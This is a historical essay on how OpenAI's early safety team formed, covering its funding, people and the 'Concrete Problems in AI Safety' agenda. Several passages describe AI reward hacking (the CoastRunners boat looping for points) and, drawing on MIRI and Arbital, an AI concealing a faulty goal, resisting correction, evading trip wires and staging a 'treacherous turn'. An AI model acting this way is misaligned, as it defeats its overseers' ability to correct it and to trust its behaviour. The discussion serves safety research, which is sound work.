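# Origins of OpenAI's safety and alignment research group, 2016–2017

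## OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in 2016

OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In the summer of 2016 Dario Amodei, a physicist who had moved into AI, joined to work mainly on AI safety, which is research on preventing AI systems from causing unintended harm. A year later the laboratory had about 55 staff. Its safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks. Amodei gave these figures in a podcast interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), which is one of the fullest accounts of the team from the time.

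The founders had promised that their laboratory would build AI safely and that everyone would share in it. Both promises were less clearly defined in 2016 than they may seem now.

### Founders, donors and legal form

The idea for OpenAI came from Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. In May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the message. A month later Altman added that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that the people in charge would keep discussing which work to open-source and which to hold back.

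OpenAI publicly announced its founding on 11 December 2015, with Ilya Sutskever, a machine learning researcher, as research director and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, as chief technology officer (OpenAI, 2015). Altman and Musk were co-chairs, and the other founding members were seven engineers and scientists. The donors were Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, along with Amazon Web Services, Infosys and Y Combinator's research arm. Together they had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

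OpenAI's $1 billion was a pledge, and the figure was chosen partly to make the laboratory look competitive. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI (2024) later reported that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

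OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes its certificate of incorporation and bylaws. Under the certificate, dated 8 December 2015, the nonprofit had no stock and therefore no shareholders. Its property was permanently dedicated to charitable purposes, and if it closed, any remaining assets would go to another charity or to a government. The bylaws made the directors the only members, and only members could elect or remove a director, so a donor without a board seat had no vote.

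The IRS, the federal tax authority, recognised OpenAI as a charity in November 2016, effective from the day it was incorporated, so donors could deduct their gifts. *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes OpenAI's application. OpenAI told the IRS that it did not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or to enter joint ventures with companies. It planned to make its research freely available but keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed.

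OpenAI paid more than charities usually do. By February 2016 members of the founding team earned $275,000 a year. Altman and Brockman had raised their salaries by $100,000 around the launch, when Altman heard that the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind was preparing counteroffers. OpenAI had no stock of its own, so it offered stock in Y Combinator or in Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Even so, one researcher it hoped to recruit was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google.

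Musk doubted the nonprofit structure from the beginning. On 20 November 2015, he told Altman by email that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better (OpenAI, December 2024). The founders reconsidered the structure in 2017, when they began to estimate how much computing power would cost.

### What the founders wrote about safety

Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the founding statement, wrote that OpenAI aimed to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity". They expected researchers to keep reducing AI's limitations until, in the extreme case, it matched people on virtually every intellectual task. Such a machine is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Amodei preferred that term to "superintelligence" because nobody knew whether machines would go well beyond the human level. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it was hard to fathom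 how much good human-level AI could do, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do if people built or used it incorrectly.

It is easier to picture a criminal or a hostile state misusing AI than a developer building it incorrectly. Much of OpenAI's early research relied on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score from a rule called the reward function, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time.

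Suppose engineers who want a tidy room train a cleaning robot this way, giving it one point for every item it drops in the bin. A robot that tips the bin out and picks everything up again will earn more points than one that stops when the floor is clear, and trial and error favours whatever earns more. The robot has not malfunctioned, but the reward function the engineers wrote did not match what they wanted.

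Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what people intend. AI safety also covers other problems. Amodei included plain unreliability, and gave the example of self-driving cars, where being safe 99.9% of the time is not nearly enough. In his view, a game-playing program, a house-cleaning robot and an AGI could all go wrong in the same way if their designers specified the goal badly, but an AGI might quickly cause a lot of harm.

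The founding statement contained no plan for research on any of this, but on the day of the launch it did contain a qualifier about safety. Conn (2015) reproduced the text in *OpenAI Announced*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In that copy, the founders want AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's site, the sentence now ends at "as possible". It is not clear when "safely" was dropped. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the line without it on 17 December, so either OpenAI changed the text within a week or Alexander edited the quotation.

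The qualifier does not seem to have been central to the drafting. Three days before the launch, Musk and Altman exchanged versions of the opening paragraphs. Both were about disseminating AI technology "as broadly as possible" and preventing its power from being concentrated in a few hands, and neither mentioned safety.

### The technical goals of June 2016

Six months later, safety had moved to the front of the mission. On 20 June 2016, Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk published a post on technical goals that gave OpenAI's mission as building safe AI and ensuring that AI's benefits are "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2016). The founders' aim had also shifted since December 2015, from distributing AI to distributing its benefits.

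The post set four goals:

- Measure progress. OpenAI would build a "living metric" of how well an agent (a program that acts in some environment) achieves its user's intended goal across many environments, including games, robotics and language tasks.
- Build a household robot. The aim was to get an off-the-shelf machine to do basic housework by means of general learning algorithms, where existing techniques handled only specific tasks.
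- Build an agent with useful understanding of natural language. It should carry out complex instructions, and ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous.
- Solve a wide variety of games with a single agent. The authors credited DeepMind's work in this area as their inspiration.

None of the four goals is about safety, although OpenAI files the post under "Safety" on its website. A metric based on the goal a user *intends* and an agent that asks before acting on an unclear order are both relevant to alignment. But OpenAI presented them as signs of a more capable agent, and chose all the projects for their potential to improve results on the metric. It also wrote that a significant fraction of the laboratory's effort was going into fundamental research, without naming safety as a subject of that research.

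This is partly because Amodei did not arrive until about July and the authors expected to add projects. The goals were also of some use for safety. To pursue the fourth, OpenAI built Universe, a platform on which agents could play thousands of browser games. Amodei was excited about it as a test bed because researchers could train an agent on one racing game, move it to another, and study how it misbehaved. Universe proved technically awkward, and by mid-2017 OpenAI was de-emphasising it. Still, the June post is fair evidence that OpenAI described safety as part of its purpose before including it in the published research plan.

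### What "open" meant

OpenAI's name suggested that it would publish everything, and Altman encouraged that reading. When the journalist Steven Levy asked at the launch whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected that it would, and that it would "just be open source and useable by everyone". In the Fortune article *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, Higginbotham (2015) reported that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. OpenAI's written commitments were looser. In its founding statement, it promised only to strongly encourage researchers to publish, and in its certificate of incorporation, it said it would seek to open-source technology "when applicable".

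Altman defended openness on safety grounds. When Levy asked whether open AI would empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that most people are good and that many AIs together would restrain the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing would counteract a single dominant AI if it went wrong.

Alexander (2015) was not satisfied with that answer. In *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay published within a week of the launch, he objected that Altman and Levy were both arguing over who would use a superhuman AI while assuming that someone would be able to. He asked readers to imagine a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until she is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins a fair race because skipping the tests is faster. The hope had been that the best researchers would side with Dr. Good and give her a lead. If she publishes everything she learns, she loses that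 lead, because Dr. Amoral can download her design and switch it on while she is still testing.

Alexander acknowledged that the argument rests on two assumptions. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly animal-level to far beyond human in a very short time. He supported this mainly by analogy with evolution, which took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears and only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. The second is that a powerful AI with a faulty goal may resist correction. He granted that if progress is slow and AIs are easy to control, the right thing to worry about is who holds them, and OpenAI's model makes the most sense. But he doubted that even this worry was serious enough to justify the risk, since competitors and governments had managed to contain Microsoft.

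An analogy with evolution is weak evidence about the speed of AI progress, and people who took the risks seriously did not all agree with Alexander. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described disagreement within the AI safety community, where many feared leaving AGI under the control of a few.

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's competitor DeepMind, sent the essay to Musk, warning that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the message to OpenAI's other leaders, and Sutskever replied without disputing the argument. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it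 existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later. Internal Tech Emails (2026) reproduced the exchange from a court exhibit.

Sutskever added in parentheses that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes", so at least one founder valued publication partly as a way to hire people. OpenAI omitted those words when it quoted the email in the main text of its March 2024 post. At the time, it was defending itself against a lawsuit in which Musk called it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as Fortune (2024) reported. The email complicates that complaint, since Musk had agreed to less openness within a month of the launch. Musk's claims failed after a trial in April and May 2026 because he had sued too late, according to Oakland Review of Books' *The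 billionaires’ duel at the courthouse* (2026). The court did not settle what the founders had promised.

In March 2016 a fact checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. In a draft answer that Musk approved, Brockman wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He added that OpenAI would give away the benefits in every case.

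OpenAI's bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, two days after Sutskever's email, did not turn this caution into a rule. In November 2015 Altman had told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. They contain no such clause. The board could have blocked a release under its general powers, but no bylaw required anyone to ask it first. Alexander had ended his essay hoping for a process like the one Altman described.

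By July 2017 Amodei was saying that people had misunderstood OpenAI's name. He told Wiblin that some thought it referred to open-source tools, and that others had for a while believed OpenAI meant to build an AGI without safety precautions and give everyone a copy. He understood the name to be about who would own and benefit from an AGI once it had been built and was under control, though he added that he had not been there when the founders chose it. His reading fits the emails of early 2016 well, but it is too kind to the founders, because the open-source reading came from Altman's own interviews.

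Open Philanthropy (2017), a grantmaker that recommended $30 million for OpenAI in March 2017, had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis at launch on distributing AI broadly, since it might prove important to keep some breakthroughs secure, but by the time of the grant it knew of no clear disagreement. In the OpenAI Charter, which The Next Web covered in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (April 2018), OpenAI restated its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and said that it expected to publish less of its research in future for safety and security reasons.

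## The research agenda in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The technical goals OpenAI published on 20 June 2016 included no safety research. A day later, six researchers, most of them outside OpenAI, released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which became the agenda of OpenAI's safety team. They described five problems that they thought machine learning researchers could start experimenting on immediately.

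Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, and Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley. John Schulman was the only author who gave OpenAI as his affiliation, although Christiano did a small part of his work on the paper there. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman described the paper as led by Google Brain researchers. OpenAI's safety team got its agenda largely from Google, when Amodei and later Christiano moved to OpenAI.

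### Five ways a cleaning robot could go wrong

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as cases where designers have a task in mind and the system they build for it does something harmful that they did not expect. This definition excludes deliberate misuse, as well as privacy and fairness, which the paper lists as separate fields. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where in the design process things went wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

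Sometimes the designers give the system the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, which is a negative side effect. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would need another for shorting electrical sockets, another for damaging walls, and so on. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests penalising change in general. The simplest version subtracts from the reward the distance, d(s_i, s_0), between the room's present state and its starting state, but a robot trained this way would also resist changes made by anyone else. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, so that only the robot's own effects count. Even then, "standing still" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

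Reward hacking, in which a system scores highly in a way its designers did not intend, is another result of a wrong objective. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If its designers notice that clean offices use more bleach and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Something similar had already happened in hardware when researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time, and it produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby PC. Among other measures, the paper suggests trip wires, which may reveal reward hacking but do not solve it. The designers deliberately leave a loophole that a well-behaved agent would not use, monitor it, and shut the agent down if the agent uses it.

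In other cases the designers can recognise good behaviour, but checking it often is impractical. The paper calls this problem both "scalable supervision" and "scalable oversight". The cleaning robot should throw out stray sweet wrappers and keep stray phones. It could always get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but so many questions would make it impractical to use. Drawing heavily on an essay by Christiano, the paper proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes, though the designers still judge it on all of them. The agent must learn which easily observed signals, such as visible dirt, predict the verdict of a careful human inspection, and when they stop predicting it. As a first experiment, the paper proposes showing the reward in a random 10% of episodes of a simple control task, to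 see whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward in every episode.

The last two problems can arise even when the objective is right, because the system is still learning or has learned from the wrong data. A robot that experiments with mopping strategies might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. The paper calls this the problem of safe exploration. One remedy is to let the system experiment freely only where it can recover from its worst possible action. A drone, for example, can experiment high above the ground, where a person or another program has time to rescue it.

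Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. A robot trained in factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. One remedy is to reweight the training examples. If offices made up 5% of the robot's training but will make up half of its work, each office example should count 0.5/0.05 = 10 times, and each factory example about 0.5 times. In the paper's notation, the weight is p\*(x)/p₀(x), the frequency of a situation in use divided by its frequency in training. The method assumes that the right response to a given situation is the same in training and in use, which designers usually cannot test, and it fails if the training included no pets. Amodei and colleagues therefore also wanted systems to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help or act cautiously.

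*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described its ideas on wrong objectives as preliminary, but its classification of five problems lasted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) called the classification commonly cited and compared three of the problems with real cases to look for what existing frameworks missed.

### Why Amodei wanted problems he could test

Amodei had worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu. He told Wiblin that a system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech would transcribe an American perfectly but do terribly with a British or Indian accent. Such systems were often highly confident in their mistakes, so nothing warned the user. Training on more varied recordings would fix the problem with accents, but Amodei wanted general principles that offered at least statistical guarantees, so that engineers would not have to rediscover the same weakness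 in every car and drone.

In an August 2016 interview reproduced in Conn (2016), *Transcript*, Amodei described looking for earlier research on such failures. He found a fair amount, but it was scattered across unconnected fields, and much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. He had also read writers from outside machine learning, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AIs smarter than humans. He found their work thought-provoking but did not see how to act on it. He told Wiblin that people discussed AGI in terms of utility functions and incentives and left many of their assumptions unstated. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, similarly called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

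That was a little unfair to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked. Its researchers had chosen problems that, according to *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, "are concrete and admit immediate progress". But they meant progress in mathematics, for instance on how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematical facts. Amodei wanted experiments that could prove him wrong. He distrusted long chains of reasoning that nobody could check against reality, because "it's really easy for people to fool themselves".

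He still hoped to learn something about AGI. Researchers already used reinforcement learning for tasks ranging from crossing a grid to playing Go, and he thought safety research could have a similar range. A weak form of distributional shift is a speech recogniser failing to follow an accent, while a strong form might be an AGI trained in a simulation and then released into the real world. Researchers would work on the weak form first and update their methods as systems improved.

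This approach appealed to people who disagreed about AGI. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei said that even Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic of long-term AI risk, had praised the paper in the press. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) called the paper a milestone. Karnofsky (2016) was also enthusiastic in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a post for Open Philanthropy, but disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisers of the organisation.

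### The boat race and Universe

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), Amodei and his colleague Jack Clark described a case of reward hacking from the lab's own work. OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

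The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) used the boat to explain the risks of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based", which roughly means that an agent gains points for moving towards the goal and loses as many for moving away. A boat that returned to where it started would then gain nothing, but in CoastRunners the targets gave it points on every lap.

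Amodei concluded that people can read a reward function, think they know what it means, and get very different behaviour. He and Clark suggested having the agent imitate human players, who would nearly all try to finish the race, or having people rate its behaviour. They thought even a very small amount of feedback might have been enough, and the safety team's 2017 work on human preferences took up that idea. They also considered letting an agent infer the usual aim of a racing game from many similar games. But if leaving the road carried only a small penalty in all those games, they thought the agent might treat it as unimportant in a setting where it mattered.

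The boat race is good evidence that reward hacking can arise in ordinary training without anyone deliberately introducing a flaw. It is weaker evidence that reward hacking is dangerous, since anyone watching the boat could see that something was wrong.

CoastRunners was one of the games in Universe, the platform that Amodei saw as a safety test bed. According to OpenAI's *Universe*, the platform could turn a program into a training environment without access to its source code. The agent saw the screen's pixels and acted through a remote desktop connection. An agent that can explore widely and take many kinds of action has more ways to misbehave, and moving it to an unfamiliar game tests how it handles distributional shift. Amodei and Clark hoped that Universe would let OpenAI discover and fix new kinds of failure quickly.

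Universe was awkward because its remote connection required the many copies of the learning program to run asynchronously. OpenAI's researchers understood only later why this worked so badly with machine learning. By July 2017 they were moving to a synchronous version, which would also make it easier to measure an agent's progress. Amodei described the original as "a little bit ahead of its time". OpenAI eventually replaced it with *Gym Retro*, a library of about 1,000 classic video games. Amodei gave only technical reasons for the change and did not suggest that OpenAI had lost interest in testing safety this way.

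### Dangers that weak systems may not show

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI (2016) considered an AI system that can represent its programmers' beliefs and desires. If the programmers discover that its objective is faulty, they will want to change it. The system is unlikely to achieve its original objective after such a change, so it has an incentive to conceal the fault. The researchers concluded that a safety method is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system failing to discover some fact or strategy.

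Arbital's *Context disaster*, an undated article from an online reference work, develops this objection most fully. A weak AI has few policies to choose from, and the one that scores highest on its goal may also be good by the standards of what people actually value. A stronger AI has more options, and the highest-scoring one may be terrible by those standards. An AI that maximises smiles might at first have no better option than to do its job well, but later it could give people heroin. If it also understood that its programmers would object and alter its goal, it might behave perfectly until they could no longer stop it. Arbital calls this deception a "treacherous turn".

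In 2016, researchers could already study how a weak agent might behave well only because it had not found a flaw in its reward. In OpenAI's boat-racing experiment, an agent too weak to find the lagoon, where it could score points without finishing the course, might simply have raced, and OpenAI would have had no reason to doubt the score. But game-playing agents of the time had no understanding of their programmers, so their good behaviour was not evidence that a more capable system wouldn't deceive people. Amodei and colleagues recognised a version of this problem when they warned that a sufficiently capable agent might detect a trip wire set to catch misbehaviour and avoid it.

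Amodei conceded much of the objection. He told Wiblin that some dangers were almost certainly specific to powerful systems, but he was much less confident that anyone could identify them in advance. He wanted to start with the problems people could identify. The rest would have to wait until very late in the process, unless someone found a way to work on them sooner. He disagreed with people at MIRI who thought catastrophe was the default outcome, or that avoiding it required solving an incredibly hard mathematical problem.

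This is a sensible argument about what to do first, but it assumes there will be time for the remaining problems. Yudkowsky disputed that assumption in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that scientists usually get unlimited retries, whereas people building AGI would have to succeed on the "first critical try". Amodei's approach looks much better if capabilities grow gradually and developers are willing to stop when a new kind of failure appears.

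The two sides were closer in 2016 than this suggests. MIRI recommended the paper to the White House science office, saying it would likely apply to more advanced systems too. Taylor and colleagues wrote that one of their eight research topics posed the same underlying technical challenge as distributional shift.

### Whether it was just machine learning

Many of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI cared about long-term safety but doubted that anyone could work on it yet. When he showed them concrete research, some replied that it was machine learning and that they did not see how it connected to AGI.

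"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes safe exploration as arguably the most studied of its five problems, and notes that progress on semi-supervised reinforcement learning would probably be useful whatever it did for safety. Any company selling speech recognition would want to fix its product's trouble with accents. The paper's contribution was clearer on side effects and reward hacking, where there was less earlier work. Engineers could usually patch such faults one at a time, so they had less reason to look for a general cause.

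Amodei did not want a sharp boundary between safety and the rest of machine learning. He answered doubters by writing another paper and explaining how it led towards AGI. He admitted to Wiblin that they might be right, in which case he would have done some useful machine learning and safety research would have had to wait anyway. If they were wrong, the field would have a head start. That reasoning leaves out the possibility that methods tested on weak systems would make developers confident enough to build a strong one, and then fail on it.

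## People, funding and place in the organisation

Amodei had little help in winning over those doubters. In July 2017, a year after he arrived, his only colleague on the safety team was still Christiano. By then the team had an ally on OpenAI's board, Holden Karnofsky, the executive director of Open Philanthropy. His seat came with a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy had recommended in March.

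### How the team formed

Greg Brockman tried and failed to recruit Amodei for OpenAI's founding team in 2015. Brockman was friends with Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he had met at Stripe. He often visited the group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco that the siblings shared with Daniela's fiancé, Karnofsky, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin that To Vima republished in 2026.

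At the house in early 2016, Brockman, Amodei and Karnofsky argued about who should be told how fast AI was advancing. Brockman thought developers had to tell the whole American public. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted the wisdom of broadcasting the most bullish views, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first.

By mid-year Amodei was impressed enough with OpenAI's researchers to leave Google Brain. He told Wiblin that he started around July. Brockman and the engineer Jie Tang welcomed him in OpenAI's *Team update August*.

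Christiano came to OpenAI before Amodei did, but not as a permanent employee. In *Team update*, an undated post from earlier in 2016, Brockman welcomed him as a new team member, without calling him an intern, while he was still a PhD student at Berkeley. A later OpenAI post with the same title, which seems to date from January 2017, lists Christiano among seven "former OpenAI interns" who had joined full-time. So he spent part of 2016 at OpenAI as an intern, which would explain why he gave Berkeley as his affiliation on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now oversees the company, dates his leadership of alignment research to 2017–2021.

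Amodei did not name the safety team's incoming third member. Geoffrey Irving is a reasonable guess, since he wrote a 2018 OpenAI paper on AI safety with Christiano and Amodei, but no direct evidence supports this. Joshua Achiam is another possibility. He started as an intern in summer 2017, worked on safety research and became a full-time employee that December, according to *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017*, techyes' repost of live coverage of the trial between Musk and Altman.

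Several other people worked with the team without belonging to it:

- Tom Brown, a startup founder who joined OpenAI at about the time Christiano became permanent, was an author of the 2017 paper on human preferences. Amodei mentioned him as a co-author but did not include him when he listed the team.
- John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".
- Jack Clark, a former Bloomberg journalist, arrived with Amodei in the summer of 2016 as Strategy and Communications Director. He co-wrote the post about the boat race, but his job was communications, policy and outreach.

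### The team's standing inside OpenAI

OpenAI grew from 45 people in about January 2017 to about 55 in July. The safety team's two members were less than 4% of the July total. Amodei also gave Wiblin a looser count of "three or four people" actively doing technical safety work, or up to about 7%. He did not name them, but Brown is an obvious candidate, and Amodei may have been counting the new recruit.

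The team mainly did technical research. It also did what Amodei called "a little bit of strategy stuff", which meant working out how to get AI developers to cooperate with one another and with policymakers. He was trying to hire more people, but OpenAI had chosen to stay small and recruit selectively.

Amodei described his colleagues as broadly supportive, despite their doubts. A large share of them thought in terms of eventually building AGI, and most considered the safety problems worth thinking about. Their support put the team of two in a fairly comfortable position, though it required little sacrifice from them in 2017 because OpenAI had no commercial products whose launches the team could delay.

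It is not clear whom Amodei reported to in 2016 and 2017. Sutskever, the research director, and Brockman seem to have run the laboratory day to day. In early 2018 Amodei agreed to stay only if Altman promised that Sutskever and Brockman would not be in charge, according to To Vima. Altman emailed the board in November 2019 to say that Amodei, as vice president of research, would report directly to him, which suggests that Amodei had not done so before. It is also unclear whether either member of the safety team managed the other. The OpenAI Foundation's statement that Christiano "led alignment research" from 2017 probably summarises his four years there, so it is weak evidence of how the team was run when it had two members.

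Jobs at OpenAI were less secure than its $1 billion in pledged funding suggested. In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and what each had contributed. OpenAI then dismissed between 10% and 20% of its staff of about 60. Hagey and Jin reported that Amodei was horrified and thought the firings needlessly cruel. By early 2018 he and Altman agreed that the firings had made employees lose faith in Brockman and Sutskever.

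### Amodei's work on capabilities

Amodei also helped make OpenAI's systems more capable. He stayed up late with Brockman training agents to play video games, and worked on the machine learning side of Universe. He told Wiblin that he did this kind of work mainly to keep up with where AI was going, and that safety partly motivated a project on transfer learning, which means applying what a system learned on one task to another.

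His most important contribution to capabilities in this period may have been "The Big Blob of Compute", a 26-page internal memo he wrote in 2017. In it he argued that machine intelligence is essentially a function of scale and that larger models will be smarter. Kevin Roose described the memo in The Atlantic on 29 September 2026, in an article based on more than 150 interviews. In a Chinese summary of Roose's article, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, 龙 credits the memo with pushing OpenAI towards large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

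That probably gives one document too much credit. Hagey and Jin wrote that Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, laid the groundwork for large language models and for OpenAI's GPT series. The memo is better evidence of what Amodei believed. If intelligence depends mostly on scale, a laboratory needs an enormous amount of money for computers to stay at the front. OpenAI later wrote that research progress in early 2017 had led its leaders to realise that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

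Amodei told Wiblin that summer that he did not think of anything he did as slowing AI down. If anything, his work might speed progress up a little, "although that's probably a minor effect". A minor effect is plausible for his experiments on reward functions, but much less so for the memo's argument that OpenAI should build bigger models, particularly since he went on to help lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

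### The Open Philanthropy grant

OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research. Open Philanthropy made a different proposal, and in March 2017 it recommended $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. In return, Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy expected general support for OpenAI to do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership and the chance it gave to influence how OpenAI approached safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He expected to argue for work on alignment wherever he saw promising projects, as well as for close study of future policy problems and for good basic research.

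Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an industrial laboratory that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It argued that such laboratories would be essential for creating places to do technical safety research, for making that research respectable, and for shaping policy if transformative AI seemed near.

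Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making the grant much larger than any other it had recommended for AI risk. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also found planning ten or more years ahead very hard, and preferred a relationship that would help it react to events over a bet on one line of research.

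Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. These ties matter because Open Philanthropy had based its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind "in large part" on its technical advisers' views, and Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI. It did not say whether the two had advised it on that choice. It did consult other AI laboratories and safety organisations, and publishing the ties let readers discount its reasoning. But Karnofsky, who would oversee OpenAI's safety work, was about to become the brother-in-law of Dario Amodei, one of the two people doing it.

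OpenAI already employed both members of the safety team before Open Philanthropy made its grant, and Open Philanthropy did not require it to enlarge the team. If OpenAI had divided the money among its teams in proportion to their headcount in July 2017, the safety team would have received about $360,000 of each year's $10 million.

### Whether safety researchers belonged at the frontier

Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI did safety and capabilities research in the same place because people have to be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety, and because a laboratory at the forefront is better placed to put safety measures into the system that somebody finally builds.

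The argument about research is fairly strong, because Amodei wanted to test his ideas on working systems and it helped to have colleagues who knew how to train them. The argument about influence is harder to assess, because it depends on whether safety researchers can get expensive safety measures adopted. It also holds only if a safety-minded laboratory does not do more harm by speeding up AI than it prevents by being careful.

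Ben Hoffman, a blogger, attacked that assumption in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017). He argued that people worried about advanced AI had persuaded wealthy donors to take the problem seriously, and that the donors had then made it worse by funding another organisation to develop AI. He thought OpenAI might not matter much if nothing useful could be done about the risks yet, but that if there was useful work to do, an extra competitor left less time to do it.

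How much this criticism matters depends on what would have happened without OpenAI. If Altman was right that AI was coming anyway, OpenAI affected who led the field more than when AI arrived. Amodei also expected OpenAI and DeepMind to cooperate on safety, which would reduce the pressure to race. But in the same year he was writing a memo about the power of scale. Hoffman's worry about acceleration looks more justified now than it did in 2017, because OpenAI went on to pursue scale earlier and more aggressively than most of its competitors.

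Hoffman criticised the grant more directly in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). Some people thought Open Philanthropy had got a bargain, because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI. Hoffman argued instead that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, which he thought was the public support of a funder known for caring about AI risk.

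But the nonprofit raised only about $135 million of that $1 billion. If the $135 million includes the grant, Open Philanthropy provided more than a fifth of it, so OpenAI had good reason to want the money. That weakens Hoffman's inference about OpenAI's motives, although an endorsement could still have been valuable to a young laboratory competing for researchers.

Open Philanthropy had said it would judge the grant partly by whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". One such difference would have been giving the safety team the power to stop new products from launching. Amodei asked for this in 2020, when he was deciding whether to leave, and OpenAI refused, so Karnofsky's seat had not secured it in the three years that the grant was meant to cover. Amodei had already written to colleagues in 2019 that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and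 that commercial pressure could override it, according to another Chinese account of Roose's article, 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026).

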